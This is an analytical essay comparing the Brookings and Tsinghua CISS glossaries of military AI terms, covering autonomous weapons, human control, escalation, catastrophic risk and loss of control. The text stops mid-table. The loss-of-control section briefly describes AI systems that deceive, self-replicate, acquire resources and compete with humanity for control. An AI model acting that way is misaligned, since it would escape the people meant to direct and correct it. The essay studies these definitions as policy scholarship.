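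This imbalance partly reflects what each government has published. Schneider said that the United States had released and publicly discussed policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. For "intelligent weapons", the Chinese team compiled its own definition from the views of Chinese scholars over the previous 20 years. The term is evidently not standard at the Pentagon, and the American team offered only a NIST phrase about "contextual autonomous capability" in unmanned systems, which does not mention weapons.

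The two texts also describe their status differently. The Brookings Institution states that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative". The Chinese text has no such disclaimer, only the words "interim findings" (阶段性成果) in its title. A reader could therefore take too much of it for government policy, especially since one entry consists entirely of passages from the government's working paper. A reader of the American text could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a definition as private opinion when it comes word for word from a Pentagon directive. The footnotes are a better guide to a definition's status than the disclaimer or its absence.

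CISS published its text in Chinese and English, and the English version sometimes hides a difference that is clear in the Chinese:

| American heading or topic | Chinese wording | Literal meaning | CISS's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | 有目的的人类控制 | purposeful human control | meaningful human control |
| Decision point | 定下决心 | to settle on a resolve | decision-making |
| Intelligent cluster/swarm systems | 集群智能/群体智能 | cluster intelligence/group intelligence | intelligent cluster/swarm systems |
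| Third feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | 无法终止性 | impossibility of termination | irreversibility |

### Autonomous weapons

The American entry repeats the Pentagon's January 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input.

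The Chinese entry under the same heading contains no definition. It quotes the working paper, which says autonomy is meant to make weapons less dependent on people and outside resources and more likely to survive in battle. The entry then argues that general bans could harm states' legitimate defence, and that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern because the drone does not kill. It says states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

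The criteria for this division are under a different heading, "weapons system". An unacceptable weapon has five basic features:

- lethality (致命性): its payload and means are sufficient to kill
- full autonomy (全自主性): no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the mission
- impossibility of termination (无法终止性): nobody has a means of stopping it once it has started
- indiscriminate killing (滥杀性): it kills automatically, whatever the conditions, place or target
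- evolution (进化性): it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people predicted.

According to the Chinese text, such weapons should 满足但不限于 ("satisfy, but not be limited to") these features. The verb suggests that a weapon must have all five, which makes the category extremely small. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop and that might kill their own soldiers. A manufacturer could also take a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch, even if the weapon still killed indiscriminately. "Not be limited to" could mean either that further features are necessary, which would make the category smaller still, or that the list is open and other weapons could also be unacceptable.

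An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control, and people can halt it at any time (随时中止其运行). It must also be able to follow humanitarian law's rules on proportionality, precaution and distinguishing soldiers from civilians. CISS's English version has only "allow human intervention at any time", which is weaker because an operator might be able to redirect a weapon without being able to stop it.

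A loitering munition is a useful test. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. Suppose that it chooses its own target, and that an operator watches on a screen and can call it off. In the American text it is an autonomous weapon, because it can attack without further input. In the Chinese text it is not unacceptable, because the operator has a means of stopping it. If it also complies with humanitarian law, it is probably acceptable. Small changes to the design or the circumstances give different results:

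| Loitering munition | Autonomous (US text)? | "Unacceptable" (Chinese text)? | "Acceptable" (Chinese text)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator picks each target and orders the dive | No | No | Probably, if it counts as autonomous at all |
| It picks its own target, and the operator can call it off | Yes | No | Probably |
| The same, but the enemy jams the radio link after launch | Yes | No, if it attacks only military targets | Doubtful, since the operator can no longer halt it |
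| It has no call-off function, attacks only military radars and does not learn | Yes | No, since it is neither indiscriminate nor evolving | No, since nobody can halt it |
| It has no call-off function, attacks anything that moves and learns in unforeseen ways | Yes | Yes | No |

The third and fourth rows show a gap in China's working paper, which proposes sorting autonomous weapons into two groups. A munition that attacks only radars and cannot be recalled meets neither set of criteria. A military might well prefer a munition without a radio link, because the enemy could jam or trace one. China may have left the gap on purpose, to keep such weapons out of a ban without having to defend them as acceptable.

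The American definition is broader than the Chinese one, but that does not mean American policy is stricter. The American definition only identifies the weapons to which Pentagon rules apply, while the five Chinese features describe weapons that Beijing says it would prohibit altogether. Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese working group, summarises the Pentagon rules in CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States"). Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

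Still, the difference could easily mislead negotiators. If China proposed a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons", an American who knew only the Pentagon's definition might wrongly think the ban covered the munition with the call-off function. A Chinese official who heard that the United States was developing "autonomous weapons" might think this meant machines that no one could stop.

### Meaningful human control

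Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. The American entry for this term has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

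The Chinese team begins its entry by noting that this is not an official military term (这不是一个官方军事术语) but a concept that scholars put forward in papers. In the team's own understanding, a human gives the final confirmation at critical points in a mission, such as checking a target, locking on to it and launching the strike, and the military does not rely entirely on the judgement of sensors or an AI system. CISS's English version omits the word "final".

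The caveat also applies to the American entry, although this isn't clear from its text. The three components come from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's own phrase, quoted elsewhere in the glossary, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Chinese reader who missed the footnote could mistake the three components for American policy and accuse Washington of breaching a standard it had never adopted.

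The two entries also set different conditions. The Chinese condition depends on when a person acts, while the American conditions depend on what that person knows and how well the weapon works. If an operator has two seconds to confirm a strike from a blurred image, the Chinese condition is met because a human has confirmed the target, but the American conditions are not, because she has too little information to judge whether the attack is lawful. If a well-trained officer launches a thoroughly tested munition into an area that he knows contains only enemy radars, and lets it choose among them, this arguably meets the American conditions because his decision to launch was informed, but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the final target.

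The Chinese text is also hard to apply to the loitering munition with a call-off function. An operator who watches and does nothing has not confirmed anything, so the munition lacks "purposeful human control". Yet it could still count as an "acceptable" weapon, even though acceptable weapons must remain under human control throughout. The Chinese team may have had a weaker kind of control in mind for these weapons. Its entry on trustworthy AI includes "controllability" (可控性), "also known as 'human control'", which requires only that people can guide, supervise, interrupt or end what a system does. Chinese officials who promise to keep a weapon under "human control" could therefore mean that someone will approve each strike, or only that someone could prevent it.

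The heading "chain of decision" raises a similar question. In the Chinese entry, the AI system identifies the target, verifies its identity and confirms that it is a lawful object of attack under the laws of war. A later step is to review the system's decision, but the entry does not specify whether a person or another program does this. Most definitions in the American entry come from a 2013 manual on joint targeting, which describes the work of military staffs and does not mention AI. The Americans do not define the last two steps in the heading, "task termination" and "task reset", so the heading probably came from the Chinese list. The two entries are hardly comparable on whether software may decide that a target is lawful.

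### Command and decision

The Chinese team uses 指挥链, the literal equivalent of "chain of command", as a heading, but immediately adds that the usual Chinese term is 指挥关系 ("command relationship"). The American and Chinese definitions are similar but not identical. The American chain is a succession of commanding *officers* through whom a superior exercises command over subordinates. The Chinese one is a continuous line of *authority* from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit (基本作战单元), and a reorganisation or a change in operational needs can replace one command relationship with another.

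The difference would matter if the two governments promised to keep AI out of the "chain of command". In the American definition every link is an officer, so a computer program could never be a link. The Chinese definition does not specify that a combat unit consists of people, so a crewless vehicle might count as one and already be at the bottom of the chain. The Chinese authors probably had ordinary military units in mind, but a drafter would have to add a sentence to exclude crewless ones.

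The entries on "command and control" create a related difficulty. The American team defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them, so people or systems can exercise control on a commander's behalf without holding any authority themselves. The Chinese team treats 指挥控制 as one activity, in which a commander directs, coordinates and restrains troops to complete a mission. An American could therefore say that an AI system carries out control but never command and mean something precise, but the statement would make little sense under the Chinese definition.

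"Decision point" has no close Chinese counterpart. The American entry defines it as a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. For example, a general might plan to decide whether to send in her reserves when enemy tanks reach a certain bridge, and the decision point is when the tanks arrive there. The nearest Chinese concept, 定下决心, is the commander's act of deciding. He receives a mission, works out what his superior intends, assesses the situation and settles on what his troops will do.

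Suppose the two sides agreed that a human must be in charge at every decision point. Under the American definition, the rule would apply when the tanks reached the bridge, but not to an attack elsewhere that no one had planned for. Under the Chinese definition, it would cover the commander's response to that attack, since he still has to choose a course of action. Neither definition would clearly cover a munition's choice between two trucks. The Chinese entry on human control has a phrase that fits this case better, "critical mission points" (关键任务点), but the Chinese team did not connect it with "decision point".

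These entries are more useful as warnings to interpreters than as definitions. If the teams had insisted on one agreed text, they might have settled for the literal translations, and readers would not have learned that Chinese officers think in terms of relationships and resolve.

### Swarms and server clusters

The worst mismatch is under the seventh Chinese entry, where the Americans give two definitions for "intelligent cluster/swarm systems", one from a UN research institute and one from another of Scharre's reports. They define a robotic swarm as a group of robots that coordinate their actions to achieve a goal, and an intelligent swarm as a network of uncrewed vehicles that do this autonomously, with some human direction at the mission level.

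The Chinese entry first defines 人工智能集群 ("artificial intelligence cluster") as a collection of AI computing units under unified control. According to the notes, the units may be accelerator chips or servers, and each server may be called a node. The American entry, by contrast, is about drones or other robots.

The Chinese original has the same definition, so CISS did not mistranslate it. The definition comes from a national standard on AI terminology, GB/T 41867-2022. The cause is probably the word 集群 (jiqun), which can refer to a group of almost anything that works together, including drones, ships or servers. The standard was written for the information technology industry, so it gives the computing sense. Whoever compiled the entry may have looked up 集群 there and not asked whether the definition fitted a list of weapons and platforms. The heading's position between autonomous weapons and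 unmanned systems should have raised doubts.

The second Chinese definition is closer to the American ones. It comes from a textbook on "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), which the book also calls 集群智能, the phrase in the entry's heading. It describes a group of many simple individuals that completes a complex task through simple cooperation, possibly without central control. This could equally describe a drone swarm, an ant colony or a piece of software. It also conflicts with the first definition, which requires unified control.

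As a result, a Chinese reader could learn from the American text what Americans mean by a "swarm", but an American reader could not learn from the Chinese text what the Chinese military calls a drone swarm or how much human direction it expects one to have. The confusion could be serious if the two countries ever discussed limits on "AI clusters", because one delegation might arrive with figures for drones and the other with figures for chips.

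Other entries differ in smaller but more deliberate ways. The Chinese definition of transparency adds that it must not harm national interests or the interests of a system's stakeholders. The American entry defines transparency only as the extent to which information is available. China has attached similar conditions to nuclear transparency, so the addition is unlikely to be accidental.

### What the participants say it changed

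Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the dialogue through the terminology group, made the fullest case for the exercise. She said that substantive talks had become increasingly difficult for a time, but that the two sides could still discuss definitions. In Xu's tidied version of her remarks, the work was "about understanding why we define things differently". Her example was "meaningful human control", where the teams had explored how their technological traditions and security cultures shaped their views. The two entries for that term do set different conditions, but the published texts do not explain why, and Dong did not say what either team had learned about the other's reasons.

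Xiao Qian's assessment was more modest. She believed the dialogue had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but conceded that tensions between the two countries had limited its progress. Meserole credited several things with building trust, including privacy, dinners, memos, war games and the glossary. The same people experienced all of these, so any improvement in understanding would be hard to attribute to the glossary in particular.

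Forrest made a much larger claim. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Forrest said that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because Brookings had reported in April 2024, almost five months before the glossaries appeared, that the two teams agreed on the principle. Neither glossary has an entry on nuclear command, either. In the same discussion, Kahl said more cautiously that the agreement had emerged in the unofficial talks and that the presidents later endorsed the principle. He did not claim that the glossary or the talks had caused the endorsement.

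In February 2025 the experts discussed more than 20 terms for AI risks, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Both teams have since extended their glossaries, and by June 2026 they had held 14 rounds of the dialogue. In its report of that month, CISS credits the dialogue and its publications with steadily improving mutual understanding. Qi writes that unofficial talks between the two countries have actually influenced policy (产生了实际政策影响), but he gives no example.

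All of these witnesses took part in the project or paid for it, and most spoke at a public event that Brookings hosted and Forrest opened. They may still be right, since only participants could know whether a conversation became clearer. But none of them described a specific misunderstanding that the glossaries cleared up, such as a session where one side used "autonomous weapon" in the Pentagon's sense and the other heard "unacceptable weapon". Such an example would be more persuasive than general praise, and the participants could probably give one without embarrassing either government.

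Evidence of official use would be harder to obtain. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks are useful partly because governments have "total deniability" about the results. An official who borrowed a definition from the glossaries would therefore have little reason to say so, and the lack of any acknowledgement is only weak evidence that nobody did. In that conversation, Edelman and his host, Ryan Hass, looked back on seven years of the dialogue without mentioning the glossaries.

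## The Brookings–Tsinghua terms for AI risk, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 glossaries mainly covered weapons and the people who command them. The two teams' next additions covered the harm that AI might do, a subject on which their governments had published fewer definitions to copy.

### Twenty proposals and nine definitions

The teams discussed the new terms in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, at the twelfth round of their dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, chaired the session on terminology. According to CISS, the aim was to classify the risks more finely, and the teams then discussed how to sort them into levels in a second session. In its announcement of the Chinese text, CISS says that the two sides proposed 20 terms and that each wrote its own definitions for nine of them. The announcement does not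 name the other 11 or explain why the teams left them undefined.

Brookings added its nine definitions to its existing web page on 15 March 2025 and a tenth term on 20 January 2026. It does not mark which entries are new, but the page has ten entries on risk and related subjects. CISS posted its own text on one of them, "loss of control", also on 20 January 2026, so the other nine must be the terms from Munich.

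| Term | American definition, in substance | Source that the team cites |
|---|---|---|
| catastrophic risk | Risk of an event that would permanently harm a fifth of a nation's people or disable half of its infrastructure or livable environment | A book on US defence planning in the 1960s |
| existential risk | The same for the whole world | The same book |
| AI controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage how a system decides and what it produces | None |
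| AI governability | The ability to build systems that do their job, to detect unintended consequences, and to switch off systems that misbehave | The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 |
| intentional escalation | An increase in military activity that crosses a significant threshold and that a state intended | A RAND Corporation primer, adapted |
| unintentional escalation | An increase that crosses such a threshold when the state did not intend or foresee this | The same primer |
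| out of control AI-powered military crisis | A technical chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop, or a use of military AI that leaves them unsure which actions are escalatory or deliberate | None |
| strategic stability | A temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to attack | None |
| dual-use technology | Goods or technologies with both civil and military uses | A State Department page on the EU's export control lists |

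The Chinese definitions of these nine terms are in a separate file, *Part I*, and the announcement reproduces none of them. The account below therefore relies on the American text. Other Chinese writing on the same subjects offers some contrast, but it is not evidence of what the Chinese team wrote.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American entry for catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds, which is rare in these glossaries. An event qualifies if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or if it would immediately make at least half of the nation's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even briefly.

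The United States has about 340 million people and China about 1.4 billion, so the first test requires permanent harm to about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. A disaster that killed 100 million Americans would count as catastrophic, but one that killed 100 million people in China would not, unless it also disabled half of the country's infrastructure or environment. In Iceland, about 80,000 victims would be enough. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, about 14% of its population, so those deaths alone would not have met the test.

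A percentage makes some sense as a rough measure of whether a country could carry on, but the team took its figures from a different problem. The footnote cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked as analysts in Robert McNamara's Pentagon. McNamara's staff wanted to know how much damage the United States had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union after a Soviet attack in order to deter one. By the late 1960s their answer was a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry. They chose this level partly because more warheads would have added little destruction. The figures were a guide to how many missiles to buy, and the team doesn't explain in the glossary why they should also mark the point at which an AI disaster becomes catastrophic.

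The American team also loosened the old criterion. McNamara's planners counted deaths and wanted to be able to destroy both people and industry. Under the entry, either kind of damage is enough, and harm to people need only be permanent, which could include blindness or a lost limb.

As a result, the infrastructure test is much easier to meet than the population test. On 28 April 2025 a blackout left almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal without power for hours, stopping trains and cutting phone service. If half of Spain's infrastructure was unusable that afternoon, the blackout was a catastrophe under the American definition, even though life was mostly back to normal the next day. But a drought that ruined half of a country's farmland over 20 years would not qualify, because the damage has to be immediate.

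Writers on AI often use a lower and simpler threshold for deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities, or severe disruption to the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. Five million deaths in China would meet that standard but would be less than 0.5 per cent of the country's population.

The entry for existential risk departs further from common usage. The same paper gives the usual definition, a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation would. The American entry instead applies the figures for a nation to the whole world. It requires permanent harm to about 1.6 billion people or the immediate loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment, and humanity could recover from either.

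| Event | Catastrophic (US entry)? | Existential (US entry)? | Existential (usual sense)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 100 million people in the United States | Yes | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 100 million people in China | No | No | No |
| Everyone in China dies, and other countries recover | Yes | No, at about 17% of the world's population | No |
| Everyone in China and the United States dies, and other countries recover | Yes | Yes, at about 21% | No |
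| AI systems take power from all governments, permanently but without violence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fifth case is doubtful because the entries don't define "harm". If the word means only death and injury, a peaceful and permanent loss of self-government would not count under either entry, although many people concerned with existential risk from AI worry about this kind of loss.

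The two American categories are at least consistent with each other. An event that harms less than 20% of the people in every nation harms less than 20% of the people in the world, so any event that meets the population test for existential risk also meets the test for catastrophic risk in at least one country. The same reasoning applies to infrastructure. The team may have preferred figures because a government can count casualties and power stations, while nobody can measure humanity's long-term potential. That is a sensible reason to have a category for very large disasters, but "existential" is a misleading name for it.

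### Escalation and crisis

The American team adapted both escalation entries from a RAND Corporation primer for military planners. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of military activities that crosses a threshold, or provokes a response that crosses one. Only one participant needs to consider the threshold significant. An American drone straying over an island that China claimed would be escalation if Beijing considered it a serious step, even if Washington thought it trivial.

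Escalation is unintentional when a state did not intend to cross the threshold or did not anticipate that its actions would cross it. This covers two kinds of mistake. In one, a targeting program misidentifies a fishing boat and sinks it, though the state never meant to attack. In the other, a state jams a satellite on purpose without knowing that its rival uses it to watch for nuclear missiles. Better testing is the remedy for the first kind of mistake, but avoiding the second requires knowing what the rival cares about.

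The satellite case also fits the entry for *intentional* escalation. That entry requires an increase in military activity "that a state intended to occur", and the state did intend the jamming, though it failed to foresee how the rival would interpret it. The definitions therefore overlap in one of the cases where governments would most need to tell them apart.

The entry's definition of unintentional escalation also covers deliberate gambles. Suppose a general sends armed drones close to a rival's fleet, thinking there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will open fire but hoping that it won't. He anticipates that he might cross a threshold but does not intend to. If the rival fires, the result would count as unintentional escalation because the entry joins the two conditions with "or". A government could therefore take serious risks on purpose and still describe the outcome as unintended.

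A CISS report on its dialogue with European experts (2026) mentions the risk of 冲突无意升级, the unintended escalation of *conflict* (冲突). The American entry refers instead to military activities, which could increase in peacetime, before there is any conflict to escalate. But CISS uses the phrase in passing, without defining it, so this is at most a hint that Chinese experts think of escalation as starting later than the American entry implies.

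The list includes the term "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which "out of control" could describe either the AI or the crisis. The American definition covers both. In the first type, the design or a technical failure of an AI-powered military asset starts a chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. In the second, a government uses such an asset intentionally, by accident or without authorisation. Governments already have, or are left with, little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will cause escalation, or whether another side's escalation is deliberate.

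In the second type, the AI may work perfectly. An army could send a swarm of drones under its full control across a border and switch them off an hour later, and the crisis would still be out of control if neither government could tell what the other intended. The definition requires *low confidence*, so it would not cover a case in which both governments were sure they understood each other and both were wrong, although this might be more dangerous than doubt.

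The Chinese participants have a similar concern. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian, who had co-chaired the session in Munich, warns that governments may find it harder to distinguish between technical malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack, and that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. Her warning is close to the second part of the American definition. But she lists malfunction and unintended escalation separately, while the American entry for unintentional escalation could include the effects of a malfunction, depending on whether a malfunction is one of "a state's actions".

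Both parts of the crisis definition require a military asset. If a company's AI agent broke into a foreign power grid and two armies went on alert, the definition would not apply until one of the armies used military AI.

### Strategic stability

The US–Chinese glossary of 2008 gave a Chinese equivalent for "strategic stability" but no definition, and the P5 glossary omitted it. The American team later defined the term as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a "rational incentive" to start using military force against its rival.

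The American definition of strategic stability is broad in that it covers military force of any kind. Many strategists apply the term only to nuclear weapons, and ask whether either side would gain by launching first. Under the American entry, strategic stability would be missing if a state could gain by seizing an island with conventional forces, even if neither side had any reason to consider a nuclear strike. Strategic stability between the United States and China would then depend partly on the balance of forces around Taiwan.

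The entry is also narrow because it omits arms races. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of AI in US Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability"), Ding and Jiang (2025), who work in Shanghai, divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability. They argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation more likely in a crisis, and that it could also set off an arms race in AI weapons that are harder to control and less transparent.

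If both countries doubled their spending on AI weapons every two years, but neither ever gained enough of an advantage to attack, this would damage strategic stability by Ding and Jiang's standard. Under the American definition, the situation would still be stable. The difference matters for arms control because only Ding and Jiang's standard gives the two governments a reason to limit such weapons before either is tempted to use them.

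The entry doesn't specify whether a "rational" incentive depends on the facts or on what a government believes, which makes the word hard to apply to errors by AI systems. If an early-warning program wrongly reports 50 incoming missiles, a government that believes the report may have a rational incentive to launch its own missiles before it loses them, even though the facts give it none. If the incentive depends on beliefs, a software fault could end strategic stability within a minute and a correction could restore it, which would fit the word "impermanent".

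### Loss of control

CISS dated its text on "loss of control" 28 December 2025, but posted it only on 20 January 2026, when Brookings added the American entry. The American entry is a single sentence. It defines loss of control as a "context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" and lists as possible causes the system's misalignment (its aims differ from those its developers intended) and its capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication. The list begins with "including", so these causes are only examples, and humans could also lose control through, for instance, a broken radio link. The entry has no footnote.

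The Chinese text is seven pages long and in two languages. Its author is Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law and belongs to the CISS terminology group. He defines loss of control in *Tsinghua CISS's Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) as a situation in which either of two things is true:

- an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives"
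- humans cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over its operation.

The first condition has no American counterpart. A system can fail to do what people wanted even while they watch it, understand the problem and switch it off. Read literally, the English version would include a translation program that mixes up two words. The Chinese version is somewhat narrower because it uses 不能 ("cannot") where the English uses "fails to", and one mistake does not show that a program cannot work as intended.

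The second condition resembles the American definition but is easier to meet. In ordinary English, people who are "unable to direct or oversee" a system can do neither. Under the Chinese condition, control is lost if either effective oversight or effective intervention is missing, so an operator who has a stop button but gets no useful warning would not count as being in control.

| Case | Loss of control (US entry)? | Loss of control (Chinese entry)? |
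|---|---|---|
| A targeting program keeps classifying ambulances as military trucks, and its operators switch it off | No | Yes, under the first condition |
| An AI agent does its assigned job, but its operators can no longer see or stop it | Yes | Yes, under the second condition |
| Engineers can see everything that an agent does but cannot influence it | Probably not, if watching counts as overseeing | Yes, under the second condition |
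| A model's developers do not understand how it reaches its decisions, but it works as intended and they can monitor and stop it | No | No |

Because the entry is unclear, an American drafter who doubted the third result could argue that oversight includes the power to correct what one sees. The drafter could also read "or" to mean that losing either ability is enough.

The fourth case shows how "loss of control" relates to the American terms of 2025. "AI controllability" requires people to understand how a system decides, so this model is not fully controllable. It may still be governable, because people can deactivate it, as the Pentagon's principle requires. The Chinese team's "controllability" (可控性) of 2024 did not require this understanding, so its nearest American counterpart is "governability". An American might therefore deny that a model is controllable, and a Chinese official might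 insist that it is, even if they agree on all the facts.

### The Chinese sources

In the English version, Li begins by saying that Chinese literature has no established definition of AI loss of control. The Chinese wording is stronger and means that no such definition yet exists (尚不存在). The English is more accurate, because Li later quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents that describes "behavioral loss of control". The white paper uses the term for an agent that leaves its intended path because of mismatched objectives, badly managed resources or drift in its development, with unpredictable physical consequences.

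English-speaking authors have not settled the matter either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that existing work often fails to explain what control is. Li does try to explain it, starting with the word's general meaning, which is to direct something and keep it within bounds. Li adds that control requires people to assess the thing clearly and accurately and to correct the process, and counts any situation that falls short of this as loss of control. Oddly, this means people can "lose" control they never had, for example over a prototype that has never worked. The American entry has the same feature, since it depends only on whether humans can direct or oversee the system now.

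Li's main Chinese source is the second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China Daily dates to 2025. It describes a future in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Li says he derived his definition from the framework and the general meaning of control, but the definition includes none of these elements. The framework's scenario would count as loss of control under his definition, but so would many ordinary failures.

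Other writers use "loss of control" only for disasters on the framework's scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it as AI systems disempowering humanity, and specifies that it does not mean losing control of a particular system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humans could lose control without AI taking it, for example through enough disruption to the food supply. The two glossary entries set a lower threshold, and either would cover a brief loss of control over one AI system in one laboratory.

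Below his definition, Li also quotes a passage from the framework about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. According to the passage, models learn some of the basic science of these weapons in training, and extremists could use the models to acquire the knowledge to design and make them. The Chinese heading calls this 失控 ("loss of control"), but here people lose control of the knowledge, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Few Americans would call this loss of control, and it doesn't fit the American entry, because a human is directing the system. In a collection on AI and non-state actors, the CISS researchers Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call it 滥用 ("misuse") and record that CISS and Brookings discussed it in Munich in February 2026.

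The English version of the weapons passage has a mistake: extremists and terrorists may be able to acquire the knowledge "without insufficient management", which literally means with sufficient management. This reverses the meaning of the Chinese, 如不能有效管控 ("if it cannot be effectively controlled"), though most readers will guess what was intended. Li attributes the passage to the framework, so the mistake may come from an earlier English translation and not from CISS.

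A less obvious difference is in the list of measures against loss of control, which include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring, emergency response and stricter management of how people use AI. In English, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for the risk of losing control. In Chinese, developers only "regularly conduct tests" (开发者定期进行测试), with no word for a requirement. An American could easily read the English version as an announcement of new regulation.

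### Two tests of control from international law

Finally, Li offers two legal definitions "for reference", both about a state's control over armed groups. He does not name the cases they come from.

"Effective control" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, because responsibility required effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

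"Overall control" comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for war crimes. In 1999 its appeals chamber had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the war in Bosnia international. It found the *Nicaragua* test too strict for an organised armed group. It held that it was enough for the state to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training and equipping it. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for state responsibility.

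Li writes that effective control, the stricter test, requires proof of direct orders for the actions in question. This is more than the court required. In its 2007 judgment, a state's instructions are an alternative to effective control, so a state could be responsible without having given an order.

Li then suggests replacing the armed group in both definitions with "the AI system". Suppose an army buys a munition that chooses its own targets. The army trains the munition's software and plans its mission, and the munition hits a radar station nobody had picked in advance. The army has overall control, because it planned and equipped the operation. It lacks effective control as Li describes it, because nobody ordered an attack on that station. If every absence of control is loss of control, as he says earlier, the army has lost control of a weapon that worked as intended. Effective control,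 the stricter test, would make every autonomous weapon out of control by design, which is hard to reconcile with China's position that some of them are acceptable. Li doesn't say which test he prefers, and his own definition of loss of control uses neither.

The analogy's more serious weakness is that the courts designed these tests to decide when a state must answer for people outside its own forces. A state is responsible for what its own army does whether or not either test is met, and a munition is part of the army's equipment. If lawyers treated the munition as a separate armed group, a government could argue that it had lost control of the weapon and so was not responsible for the deaths.

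## The words used in official US–Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The first official US–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, more than three months before the Brookings and CISS teams published their glossaries. The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint text. Washington raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on technology. Ryan Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" in his conversation with Edelman for Brookings, because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and likely results. Sun and Zhang (2024), writing from Tsinghua in *AI*, made a similar complaint. A glossary would have helped little, because the delegations disagreed about what to discuss rather than the meaning of words.

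### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout also refers to control by humans (由人类控制) and to the use of nuclear weapons (核武器使用). The two passages have much the same scope, which is limited to the use of nuclear weapons.

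The principle covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the information behind the decision or the steps that follow it. Suppose an early-warning program reports 50 incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond. If he orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the principle requires, even though everything he knew about the attack came from the program. The United States had already promised more on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

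Later paraphrases differ in scope more than the readouts do. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24, stays close to the original by referring to "the decision to fire nuclear weapons". Sun Chenghao of CISS, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says the principle ensures that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". Read literally, this would also cover software that steers a missile after an authorised launch. Sun probably didn't mean to go that far, because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to break these systems down into steps and look for acceptable red lines at each one.

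### One dialogue with two names

Officials held no further AI dialogue under Biden. In May 2026 President Trump met Xi in Beijing, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". TAG24 reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese description covered the development and governance of AI in general, while Bessent's covered one security risk.

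The two governments then gave the talks different names:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Name or description of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| May | Chinese foreign ministry | "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
| 24 September | Chinese commerce ministry | 就人工智能进行了首次对话 ("held a first dialogue on AI") |
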